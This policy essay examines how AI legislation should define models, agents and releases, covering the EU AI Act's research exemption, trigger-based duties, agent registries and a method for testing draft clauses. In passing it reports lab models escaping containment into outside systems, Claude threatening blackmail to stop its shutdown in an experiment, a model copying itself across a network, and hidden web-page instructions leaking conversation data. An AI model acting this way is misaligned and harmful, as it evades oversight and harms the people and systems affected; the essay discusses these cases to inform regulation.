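The first half of this argument is very strong, because the incidents happened during development and it is hard to see how a law that applies only from release could have required better containment. The second half depends on how common the problem is and whether regulators can tell a dangerous experiment from a safe one. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but that count could mix trivial faults with serious ones. The known cases are good evidence for containment standards and compulsory incident reports, but weaker evidence for requiring permission to train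 a model, because the failures were in how companies ran their tests.

### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

It is uncertain whether the AI Act already covers such tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, quotes Article 2(8) as exempting "any research, testing or development activity" before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

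*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers conclude the Act does not cover the summer's tests. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation built around a product's entry to the market, which makes it awkward to apply to a model that was never on the market but still broke into a real company.

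The Commission holds that the duties last from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. The statute gives this view some support, because Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the compute threshold. That can happen before training ends, so at least one duty can begin before there is anything to sell. But a duty to notify is much narrower than a duty to contain a test, and the broader claim relies largely on recitals and guidelines, which don't bind the courts.

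The hardest case is a model that the developer never intends to sell. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, finds several ways to bring it under the Act. One starts from the rule that a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union". The Act has no equivalent rule for models and mentions only placing them on the market. Recital 97 helps to fill this gap, because under it a provider that builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. If Larkmoor had engineers in Dublin using a coding tool built on L-3, the model would then be on the EU market from 3 May. If all its engineers were in California, this route would not apply, though another applies when people in the EU use a system's output.

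Under Pistillo's proposal for making the articles consistent, the Act does not cover testing before staff begin to use a model, but it does cover staff use unless the sole purpose is scientific research. This distinction is sensible, but it might not cover a model that escapes during its first tests. It also gives companies a reason to describe product development as scientific research. Whether the Act would cover the July incident depends on what else OpenAI's staff were doing with the research model, which the company knows better than any regulator.

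The AI Office has sent both OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but Constantin reports that the office found them insufficient. Formal cases could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Even if the Commission won, its strongest powers are to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, and these do little about a model that was never for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators specify what they could require instead, such as no internet access until the company fixes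 the problem.

### The burden on research

There is a good reason for the research exemption. Scientists need to try things that may not work, and requiring approval for each experiment would slow them down and favour companies with large legal departments. Perault makes a similar objection to any rule on development. Companies also find out whether a model can hack by letting it try, so a law that makes such safety tests expensive or legally risky may lead to fewer of them, and a company that doesn't test will have no dangerous results to report.

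Much of this burden depends on how the drafter writes the rule. A university group training a small model would be far below the compute thresholds, and the duties would fall on a few companies that already employ security staff. SB 53 also has a useful exception for testing. It doesn't count a model's deception as an incident when it occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it, so a developer can look for bad behaviour without having to report each instance it finds. A similar exception could protect any test that stays within its test environment and end when the model reaches someone else's system.

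Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, also rejects a ban on research. He told Soares that Europe needs clearer rules and fines large enough to deter irresponsible conduct, and that the AI Office needs more resources and expertise to use its existing powers. More resources would not settle what the exemption means, but the legislature could do so by stating which duties apply during testing.

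### Using several triggers

No single date suits every duty. At the start of training, officials can check security but not the model's abilities. By release, they can test the finished model, but it is too late to prevent seven weeks of internal use. A drafter can instead have each event trigger the smallest duty that is useful at that point.

| Trigger | Duty | When Larkmoor would have to act |
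|---|---|---|
| Planned start of a training run above the compute threshold | Short notice giving planned compute, security and containment for tests | Before 11 January |
| First use by staff outside the test team, or first connection to real systems | Confidential risk assessment | Before 3 May |
| Release of a model | Public report with test results for the weights in the product | Before 22 June |
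| New product with new tools or permissions | Short supplement on the added risks | Before 14 September |
| More training of released weights | Entry in a log, and a full report if repeated tests show a material change | By 9 November |
| A model reaches an outside system without permission | Incident report within days | At any time |

On this timetable, Larkmoor would keep a log and file four documents. It would file a fifth if the November tests showed a material change, and more if there were an incident. It would not have to report the system prompt of 20 July, but could record it in the same log, where an inspector could find it if the product began to behave badly. The law would also have to specify which tests the company repeats after more training. Otherwise developers would have as much discretion over what counts as a "material change" as they have over "substantially modified"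 in SB 53.

Companies could still delay the second duty by calling ordinary work a test. The clause should therefore depend on facts that can be checked in records, such as how many people have access and whether the model can change the company's code or reach the internet. Evaluators working inside a company could compare those records with what its staff do.

This timetable is longer and harder to pass than a rule about launches. If legislators can agree on only one addition to a law like SB 53, a broader duty to report incidents would be the least burdensome, because it requires little until something goes wrong. But it works only after a model has reached someone else's system. The next most valuable addition would be requiring the internal-use assessment before the engineers get access, instead of up to three months later.

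## Distinguishing an agent from a chatbot

For eight weeks in the autumn of 2027, Lark Chat and Lark Desk run on the same June checkpoint, so a regulator cannot tell from the model's files which product can send email. A law that requires a new report when a product gains tools, or that sets separate duties for agents, needs a definition that distinguishes agents from chatbots.

### Planning a trip with one model

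Suppose a user in Boston types that she has to be in Lisbon by noon on 5 March and can spend $700. In a plain chatbot, the software puts her message after the system prompt and sends both to the model. The model produces a few paragraphs about airlines and typical fares, the software displays them, and nothing more happens until she types again. If the advice is bad, she may notice before she buys anything.

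Now suppose a travel company connects the same checkpoint to a flight search, her calendar, her email, and a booking site that holds her card details. The software sends the model her message, along with a description of each tool and the format for requesting it.

| Cycle | Text the model produces | What the software does | Result added to the next input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request to search for flights arriving by noon on 5 March | Runs the search | Five flights, from $610 to $890 |
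| 2 | Request to read the calendar for 4 March | Reads the calendar | A meeting in Boston until 5 pm |
| 3 | Request to book the 9 pm flight for $640 | Checks the spending limit and charges the card | A booking number |
| 4 | Request to email the itinerary to a colleague | Sends the email | Confirmation |
| 5 | A message that the trip is booked | Displays it and stops | None |

As with Lark Desk, the model only produces text, and the software carries out each request. The software then sends the whole record of requests and results back to the model, so the choice of flight in the third cycle can depend on the meeting found in the second. The cycles normally end when the model produces an ordinary message instead of a request.

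An agent's memory is usually text too. When the job ends, the software might save a note that the user prefers night flights and later paste it into the input for her next trip. The software's permissions are the access she has given it to her accounts. They might let it read her calendar without changing it, or charge her card up to $700. The company could also make the software pause before the third cycle and ask her to approve the booking.

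Both products use the same weights, but the agent adds tools, a repeating cycle, saved notes and access to accounts. The travel company programs the cycle and chooses the tools, the user connects her accounts, and the airline decides whether she can get a refund. Larkmoor, which trained the model, may control none of this.

### Osmond and Jego's four errors

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven documents on AI with material from six developers: Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta. They found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI and named four errors that recur in the documents.

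The sample is weaker than it first appears. Only nine of the eleven documents come from public bodies; the other two are a press release from the Bank of Singapore and an academic working paper. Four of the nine, including the EU's AI Act and a 2020 framework from Singapore, don't define agents. The developers' material includes marketing pages, which are a questionable standard for technical accuracy.

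The error Osmond and Jego find most often is describing software as if it were a person. The New South Wales government, for example, says in its guidance that agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide". Osmond and Jego object that a language model only predicts tokens, and that rules about its "judgement" distract regulators from the tool permissions and access controls they could audit. This is good advice about what to inspect, but the vocabulary seems a smaller problem, since their own proposed definition describes an agent as "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions".

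Osmond and Jego also claim that an agent's behaviour is strictly bounded by its system prompt, its permissions and the code around it. Code can enforce a spending limit, but a system prompt is just more text in the input, and a model may not follow it. Permissions have limits too. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal and access to a simulated company's email. Claude found messages showing that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information from other messages unless they cancelled the plan. It had permission to read the email, and nobody had told it to use the contents for blackmail. Osmond and Jego dismiss an earlier warning from the EU's data protection supervisor that agents might find new uses for personal data, saying it treats software like a sentient employee.

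Their criticism of the G7 governments has a similar weakness. The governments warned about "self-replicating" models in a code of conduct, and Osmond and Jego reply that a model can only write code, which some other, badly contained system might run. They describe the mechanism correctly, but the danger remains. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic test from October 2026 in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines in a small network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivial to break into, so the test shows that a model can copy itself once it has access, but provides little evidence about whether it could get access on its own.

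Osmond and Jego argue more convincingly against a second error, defining agency by the number of agents. The data protection supervisor and a European Commission report both reserve the term "agentic AI" for several agents working under a coordinator. A law with that definition would miss the travel product, which has only one model but can still spend $640. Osmond and Jego also point out that a small, old model with write access to a database can do more than a frontier model that only produces text, so drafters can't use a compute threshold to identify which products are agents.

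The New South Wales guidance is also wrong to say that an agent "adapts continuously through learning", because the weights of a deployed agent normally stay fixed while it works. A law that required a new assessment whenever an agent "learned" something could require one each time the travel product saved a note about seats. Saved notes are still part of the system under the test that Sun and colleagues proposed, so Osmond and Jego go too far when they say that the system has not changed at all in such cases. If a fraudulent email gets the software to save the note "always use this booking site", every later trip is at risk, even though the weights are the same. Some companies also retrain models on users' feedback, as Larkmoor does before its November update.

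The remaining error, treating autonomy as a matter of degree, is the most open to dispute.

Osmond and Jego blame all four errors mainly on a lack of computer scientists and engineers at the drafting stage. They cite no drafting records, membership lists or interviews, and seem to have inferred the absence of experts from the mistakes. The OECD's definitions are evidence against this explanation, because they ended up confused even though experts had worked on them. Technical knowledge doesn't prevent every mistake, either. Osmond is a law researcher and Jego is an engineering researcher, yet they write that a model predicts tokens "to minimise a loss function". Developers minimise a loss function when they train a model, not when someone uses it.

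Their survey also leaves out the document closest to their own advice, Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The Infocomm Media Development Authority published it in January 2026, two months before their paper. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. The framework is voluntary, but a drafter could turn much of it into duties that an inspector can check.

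### Whether autonomy comes in levels

The AI Act and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology both describe AI systems as having "varying levels of autonomy". Osmond and Jego call this a fallacy. In their view, a chatbot becomes an agent when someone builds a loop with tools around the model, and this is a difference in kind. They argue that putting both products on one scale hides the engineering decision that matters.

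An inspector can look for a cycle and tools in the code, as Osmond and Jego say, but a chatbot that runs three web searches before it answers has both, and most people would not call it an agent. Products with a cycle also differ widely in how much they do before a person steps in. Osmond and Jego themselves complain that regulators protect "Level 3" agents by defining agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5", a complaint that assumes there are levels.

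The best-developed scale for agents is probably *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng and colleagues, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published. It has five levels, each named after the role left to the user. Applied to the Lisbon trip, they would look roughly like this:

- As an *operator*, the user runs the search and asks the software for help with single steps.
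- As a *collaborator*, she shares the work and can take over at any point.
- As a *consultant*, she answers questions about her preferences while the software leads.
- As an *approver*, she steps in only for risky actions, such as the payment.
- As an *observer*, she can watch and stop the software but approves nothing.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. This answers much of Osmond and Jego's complaint, because the product's builder chooses the level and a regulator can see it.

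It would still be hard to write the five levels into a statute. One product may allow several of them, depending on its settings and the task. An approver who clicks "approve" forty times without reading is in practice an observer. The line between collaborator and consultant is also too fine for a court to apply. A drafter can keep the useful part of the levels by asking which actions need approval and how many steps the software can take before it has to prompt the user.

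### What the chatbot laws and agent bills define

Laws on chatbots define them by how they talk. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers systems with a natural language interface that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or technical assistance, as well as some video game characters and voice-activated speakers. New York's 2025 law also refers to a chatbot's ability to remember a user's history or start conversations unprompted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, which describes California's definition as slightly broader.

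These definitions suit the harm they address. SB 243 requires companies to maintain a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, and to remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. These duties apply whether or not the product can take actions such as booking a flight. But software that the definitions exclude isn't necessarily harmless. A customer service bot that issues refunds is outside SB 243, even though it can move money and a companion chatbot usually can't.

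The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), a bill to protect children from chatbots, uses a much wider definition. The version that a committee reported in May 2026 covers software that takes open-ended input in ordinary language and "generates responses that are not fully predetermined". It excludes software that gives only limited replies and can't discuss anything beyond a narrow purpose. Under this definition, the travel product would be a chatbot if it could also talk about football. Almost any agent that takes typed instructions would be one too.

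The digital rights group EFF argued that the bill's definitions could cover search summaries, research tools and customer service software. It seems to have been criticizing the bill as introduced, which defined an "AI companion" partly as a chatbot designed to encourage "interpersonal or emotional interaction". The committee's version is narrower, requiring signs of a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, such as persistent affection or a fixed persona. It also applies only to companies that offer chatbots publicly to consumers, which would probably exclude Lark Desk. The underlying definition of a chatbot is almost as wide as before. Duball reports in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* that the Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously. The House version, in *GUARD Act* from Representative Blake Moore's office, keeps the original opening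 words on companions, so the two chambers may have to settle which text to use.

McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape the wording of state chatbot bills to exempt some of their key products. An exclusion for "productivity" software could exempt a general assistant that teenagers confide in if it is marketed as a productivity tool, although the word "only" in California's law makes this harder.

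Bills on agents are newer. Senator Mark Warner announced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026, after releasing a draft in June. The bill would require large online platforms to let users' agents work on their sites, and the agents would owe their users duties similar to a trustee's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) from Warner's office defines a "custodial user agent" as a "software-based agent" that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner".

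This wording works for granting a privilege. A platform has to admit an agent that meets the conditions and can presumably turn away one that doesn't. It would work badly in a law meant to control dangerous agents, because an undisclosed agent with no limits and no way to revoke its access would fall outside the definition. The draft also uses "agent" to define an agent and doesn't require the software to use AI, so a simple script that posts a user's holiday photographs might qualify.

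Two other bills respond to the summer's break-ins. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026). It calls for national standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents in government and company networks (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make operators and developers of agents liable for hacking under both criminal and civil law (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Precise wording matters most in a criminal law because people need to know beforehand whether it applies to them.

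The EU has no separate category for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the AI Act, but only some are high-risk. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. An agent's legal status could therefore depend more on these documents than on whether it can access a bank account. The EU's code of practice has a better approach to testing, under which developers of the riskiest models should evaluate them with tools and supporting software attached. This shows that a regulator can require tests of agents without first defining "agent".

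### Four questions an inspector can answer

A drafter can avoid words like "reason" and "autonomous" by asking about facts that appear in a product's code, settings and logs.

1. Can it act outside the conversation, for example by sending a message, changing a file or spending money?
2. Whose accounts and permissions does it use?
3. How many steps can it take before a person has to approve one?
4. Can someone undo the action, and at what cost?

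Legislators can use the first question to decide whether a product is an agent. A statute might define an agent as "an AI system that can select and use tools to change information, property or legal obligations outside the conversation". Legislators can then use the other three questions to decide how heavy an agent's duties should be.

Blycha and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that selects and takes actions towards a goal "without a human approving each action". An inspector can check whether a human approves each action, but a company could escape a law based on this definition by adding an approval button that hurried users press without reading. A safer law would cover products based on what they can do and reduce the company's duties if the approval step works.

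The table applies the questions to five products. The facts about Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, come from Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). In December 2026, OpenAI made its personal agents, called Dots, available to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and can do so proactively.

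| Product | Acts outside the conversation? | Whose permissions? | Steps without approval | Can someone undo it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot without tools | No | None | None | No outside action to undo | Chatbot |
| Lark Chat with web search | Reads pages but changes nothing | Larkmoor's search service | Several searches | Not if a search reveals private data | Chatbot, with a security check |
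| Operator, mid-2025 | Yes, on websites | The user's | Some browsing, but the user enters a name and card for each purchase | Depends on the seller | Agent with light duties |
| Lark Desk | Yes, it sends email | The accountancy firm's | Until the job ends or reaches a limit | Not once it sends an email | Agent with fuller duties |
| Dots | Yes, including email and purchases | Accounts the user connects | Can start work without a request | Some purchases, but not emails | Agent with the fullest duties |

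Web search is the hardest case because the software appears only to read, but requesting a web page also sends information to whoever runs the site. A malicious page could contain hidden instructions that lead the model to put details from the conversation into the next address it requests. This risk calls for a security test, but it probably doesn't justify regulating every chatbot with a search tool as strictly as an agent that can spend money.

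Operator and Dots show why a product's name or general description is a poor guide. Both are OpenAI agents that use websites for people, but in mid-2025 users had to type in their own details before Operator could buy groceries. If a company removes that step, the answer to the third question changes and the product should carry heavier duties, even if the model is the same. A regulator examining Dots would need to know which actions OpenAI lets users approve in advance.

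The test doesn't measure how dangerous a product is. A companion chatbot can do serious harm without any tools, as the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths allege. A law should therefore let one product be both a chatbot and an agent. A Dot that acts as a lonely teenager's friend and has a parent's credit card needs the protections for both conversation and payments.

Reversibility is also hard to judge. A company can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but that doesn't undo what a customer did after relying on the wrong one. An agent might also take thousands of small, reversible steps that together do lasting damage, such as booking and cancelling every room in a hotel. The law could address this by limiting the total number or value of actions as well as each individual action. Permissions show only what an agent should be able to do. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems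 without permission, so inspectors also need logs of what agents did.

### Hadfield's proposal to register agents

Once an agent can buy things and sign contracts, the people who deal with it need to know who is responsible for it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, gives the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling products online. It might hire a survey firm, order goods, rent a warehouse and set prices. If it doesn't pay the rent, the warehouse's owner could sue the agent's user, but may have no way of finding out who that is.

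Hadfield proposes that agents have a public, lasting and traceable identity, and compares this with company law. A business has to register a name and an address where a court can deliver legal papers, so a supplier can sue it without tracing its shareholders. If a legislature makes the user or the developer liable for what an agent does, it would also have to require a public record linking every agent to an accountable person or business. Private registries could help their own members, but she thinks only a public one can protect everybody else.

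Enforcement would rely partly on the businesses that deal with agents. An airline, for example, would have a legal duty to check an agent's registration before selling it a ticket, much as employers check that a new employee is allowed to work. The government could then revoke the registration of an agent that broke the rules, which Hadfield calls a kind of "off-switch". The agent's software would still run, but it would lose most of its economic value because lawful businesses would refuse to deal with it.

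She also thinks there is a reasonable chance that agents will eventually need to sue and be sued in their own name, as companies do. They would then need assets or insurance to pay claims. This is a much bigger step than a registry, and a legislature could require registration while leaving all liability with people and companies.

Warner's bill would also create a registry, which CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes as a list of companies that sell agent software and certify its privacy and security. The airline could use it to check that a travel product comes from a vetted company, but not to identify the customer who sent the agent. According to a summary from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), agents would also have to show websites that they have valid authorisation, which partly fills this gap. The EU's database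 of high-risk systems likewise records systems and their providers, and Blycha and colleagues think it probably misses most agents.

The people who run a registry also have to decide what counts as one agent. If the travel company starts a new copy of its software for every trip, it could register the product once, each customer's version, or every copy. A single entry for the product would be easy to maintain but wouldn't identify the customer. An entry for every copy might create millions of records a day, and a public list of who uses which agents could reveal a lot about people's private lives. Blycha and colleagues describe a plan by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach that would use three tiers. The lowest gives an agent only an identifier, the middle one records its function, its data access and who is responsible for it, and the highest adds a bond to cover claims.

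The checks may be the weakest part. An agent that logs in to the airline's website with the user's password can look just like the user, so the airline may not know to check. Criminals won't register their agents, and an agent that copies itself to other machines may have no responsible person to record. Blycha and colleagues, who promote their own registry design, accept that registration can't stop an agent from breaking into a device and that its benefits depend on how many agents and businesses take part.

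A legislature could start with agents that make payments or sign contracts through a direct software connection, because these are the easiest to check. Banks and large sellers already verify customers on those connections, so they could ask for a registration number at the same time. The public record could name the company that runs the agent. That company would keep the customer's name confidential and release it only when a court needed it to settle a claim.

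## Testing a draft definition and keeping it current

A committee can agree on sensible definitions of a model, an agent and a release, and still combine them in a clause that covers the wrong products. Its staff can find many of these faults before a vote by working out with an engineer how the clause would apply to a few specific cases.

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook from the policy group Aspen Digital, lists the questions that legislative staff routinely face when they draft a definition: what the law covers, who has duties under it, who has discretion, and how it will treat future technologies. The handbook assumes that no single definition of AI is correct for every law. Testing a draft on real or invented cases can show what the law covers and who has duties under it, but the answers about discretion and future technologies depend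 largely on who can change the definition later.

### How to run the test

1. The sponsor writes one sentence on the harm that the clause should prevent.
2. An engineer describes six cases in plain facts: who trained the weights, who runs the software, what it can reach and who can use it.
3. The sponsor decides which cases the law should cover and who should owe the duty, without looking at the draft.
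4. A lawyer and an engineer separately apply the draft to every case and mark the words that decided their answers.
5. Staff count an error wherever the draft gives the wrong answer, puts the duty on the wrong party, or leaves the two readers disagreeing.
6. The drafter changes the words that caused the errors, and the readers run all six cases again.

The sponsor does the third step because it is a question of values. The fourth step needs two readers because a phrase that means one thing to a lawyer and another to an engineer may well end up in court. Sun and colleagues based their criteria for a good definition partly on ISO 704, an international standard on terminology, and on legal drafting scholarship. They want a definition that non-specialists can understand and apply, but that also matches how engineers use the words.

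### A first draft with five errors

Suppose a senator wants somebody to check what damage a powerful model could do before a company connects it to real accounts or computers. Her staff write this clause:

> The developer of any AI model released to the public that can act autonomously shall submit a safety report before the release. "AI" has the meaning given in section 9401(3) of title 15, United States Code.

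| Case | Does the draft cover it? | Should it? | Who would owe the report? | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased checkpoint that Larkmoor's engineers connect to the company's code | No | Yes | Nobody, though Larkmoor should | Yes |
| Small model that Larkmoor trains on L-3's answers and sells inside a cheap email agent; it hacks almost as well as L-3 | Readers disagree | Yes | Larkmoor, if anyone | Yes |
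| Lark Chat with a new system prompt and the same weights | No | No | Nobody | No |
| Open-weight model from a foreign laboratory, which a freight firm turns into an agent that books and pays for shipments | Readers disagree | Yes | The laboratory, if anyone, though the freight firm should | Yes |
| Larkmoor's office assistant, which edits files and switches between L-3 and an older model | Readers disagree | Yes | Larkmoor, but for one report, two or none | Yes |
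| Scheduling tool that follows fixed rules to find a free hour and book a room | Yes | No | The tool's maker | Yes |

The phrase "can act autonomously" causes most of the disagreement. The engineer points out that weights only produce text, so no language model can act by itself. The lawyer looks at the product customers get, which does act. Sun and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Krafft and others that found a similar split: AI researchers defined AI by its technical functions, while policymakers compared it to human thought and behaviour.

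The clause doesn't apply to the freight firm because the firm trained no model and so isn't a "developer". If the clause covers the firm's agent at all, the foreign laboratory would have had to report on a product that didn't exist when it published the weights. Cavello and colleagues warn that accompanying terms such as "developer" and "deployer" often matter as much as the definition of AI.

The borrowed definition covers the scheduling tool. Section 9401(3) includes any "machine-based system" that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of objectives people have set. The tool has no trained weights, but it qualifies because it decides on an hour and a room. Both readers also call it autonomous because it does this without asking anyone.

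### Two redrafts

The staff drop "autonomously", "developer" and the borrowed definition, and use the EU's compute threshold:

> A company shall submit a safety report before it deploys or changes a system that contains a covered model. A "covered model" is a set of weights trained using more than 10²⁵ operations, together with the architecture needed to run them.

This version covers the unreleased checkpoint, the freight firm's agent (if training the open-weight model took, say, 4 × 10²⁵ operations) and the office assistant, and it leaves out the scheduling tool. But it doesn't cover the small model, whose training took only about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Rewriting a system prompt also counts as changing a system, so Larkmoor would have to file a report for telling Lark Chat to flatter users less. The first draft got this case right, so staff would miss the new error if they reran only the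 five cases that draft failed.

Deleting "or changes" would fix the prompt case, but Larkmoor could then file a report on a harmless product and give it access to customers' bank accounts a week later. The staff instead tie the duty to what the model can reach:

> (a) A company shall submit a safety report before it first lets a covered model change information, property or legal obligations outside a conversation, and again before it gives the model new tools or permissions for doing so.
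>
> (b) A "covered model" is a set of trained weights, with the architecture needed to run them, whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations.
>
> (c) The Office shall presume that a model trained mainly on a covered model's output is also a covered model, unless the company shows that the model scores below the Office's threshold on a published hacking test.

"The Office" is whichever agency enforces the law.

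| Case | Who should owe a report | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased checkpoint | Larkmoor | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Small model trained on L-3's answers | Larkmoor | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| New system prompt | Nobody | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Open-weight model made into an agent | Freight firm | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Product that switches models | Larkmoor | Wrong | Right | Right |
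| Scheduling tool | Nobody | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Errors | | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The third draft did well partly because its drafters already knew the cases. Machine-learning engineers have the same problem when a model has seen the test questions during training, so they keep some questions back. The engineer helping the committee should likewise keep some cases from the drafters. Suppose one is a safety test in April, in which Larkmoor lets a checkpoint change files on sealed-off computers to find out whether it can hack. Clause (a) would require a safety report before this test, even though the report is supposed to include the test's results. The staff could exempt tests in a sealed environment, as long as the exemption ends if the model gets out, as OpenAI's models did in July.

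The error count is only a rough guide. It treats failing to cover a model that can hack the same as wrongly covering a scheduling tool, though the sponsor may care far more about one error than the other. Whoever chooses the test cases can also influence the result, and a lobbyist can always find a case that makes a rule look absurd. A clause that passes the test applies to the companies the sponsor had in mind, but the reports it requires may still not prevent any harm.

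### Borrowed definitions and new labels

Borrowing a definition, as the senator's staff did in their first draft, is normal. Cavello and colleagues spoke to legislative staff and found that they reused the same wording in laws with very different goals, often without knowing what the original drafters had assumed. They trace almost every legal definition of AI to one of four sources: a US defence act of 2018, the OECD's recommendation, a 2019 bill on automated decisions, and the EU's AI Act.

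Drafters copy the defence act's definition unchanged more often than any other. It has five alternative parts, including one for systems that work "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight" and another for "a set of techniques". Mark Dalton, who analyses the act in the handbook, explains that it gave the Department of Defense a shared vocabulary and helped to justify spending on AI. A very broad definition does little harm when used for those purposes. In a law that puts duties on companies, the same words might cover the scheduling tool, and it is unclear how a company could file a safety report on a technique.

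On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" on their websites and in reports and other non-statutory documents. The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever section 9401(3) already covers. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, existing regulations and contracts don't need rewriting, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to consider.

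Federal agencies now call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", but its legal definition has not changed. A tool that books meeting rooms was probably "artificial intelligence" in federal law before the order, so agencies would now call it Super Intelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, points out that most people in the industry use that term for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. Representative Ted Lieu expects a third usage, in which Congress keeps saying "AI" from 2027 and reserves "SI" for frontier language models that have reached or come close to superintelligence.

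A bill that used the words without defining them would leave a court to choose between these meanings. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. If that ban used the order's definition, it would outlaw the scheduling tool.

Agencies have not fully switched terms either. Giella found both terms on the State Department's page about one initiative, and "AI" in half of the 12 science projects listed in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence. Governor Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws and industry standards. A drafter can avoid most of this trouble by giving the defined term a plain name that no one is likely to rebrand, such as "covered model".

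Some laws don't need to define AI. In the handbook's closing essay, Garcia observes that discrimination, unsafe products and deception are all older than AI, and that a law can often prohibit the harm directly. Such a law can also last longer. The 2019 bill covered automated decisions of any kind, so its definition needed no update after ChatGPT came out, while the OECD had to revise its own. A rule requiring anyone whose software spends other people's money to set a spending limit would cover the freight firm's agent without mentioning AI. But the senator wants a few companies to test their models before anything goes wrong, so her law has to identify those models.

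### Ways to keep a definition current

The 10²⁵ threshold in clause (b) will go out of date, as the limit in US export controls on supercomputers did in the 1990s. Those controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that ordinary commercial computers soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became useless, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best". The power to change the number would let officials update an outdated limit, but not replace a measure that no longer works.

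The usual remedy is to let an agency set the threshold. Its main weakness in the United States is delay. Getting from a proposal to a final rule can take from several months to several years, and the rule normally takes effect at least 30 to 60 days after that. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. Ho and colleagues estimate that developers would need only 1/36 of the compute to reach the same ability after a two-year delay. Congress can set a deadline or shorten the comment period, though comments also help an agency find its mistakes.

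SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations until January 2027, when a state agency's figure was due to replace it. If the agency hadn't adopted one by then, the original threshold would have stayed in force. This fallback is useful because it prevents a gap in the law, but it also lets an agency keep an outdated number by doing nothing.

Delegation through an executive order is less secure because the next president can revoke the order. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order, which had required the Commerce Department to keep the definition of covered models up to date.

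An agency can also use a test instead of a number, such as the classified hacking test in President Trump's June 2026 order. Officials can revise such a test as models improve, and because it is secret, developers can't easily train a model to do badly on it. But a company that can't see the test can't work out in advance whether the rules will apply to its model. Clause (c) therefore refers to a published test, although developers could train a model to do badly on a test they can see.

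A scheduled review requires someone to re-examine the definition on a fixed date. California's SB 53 requires yearly recommendations, but the legislature can ignore them, and a department that expects this may put little effort into them. The review would be more useful if officials had to rerun the case test each year, with new cases from recent products and incidents, and publish the errors they found.

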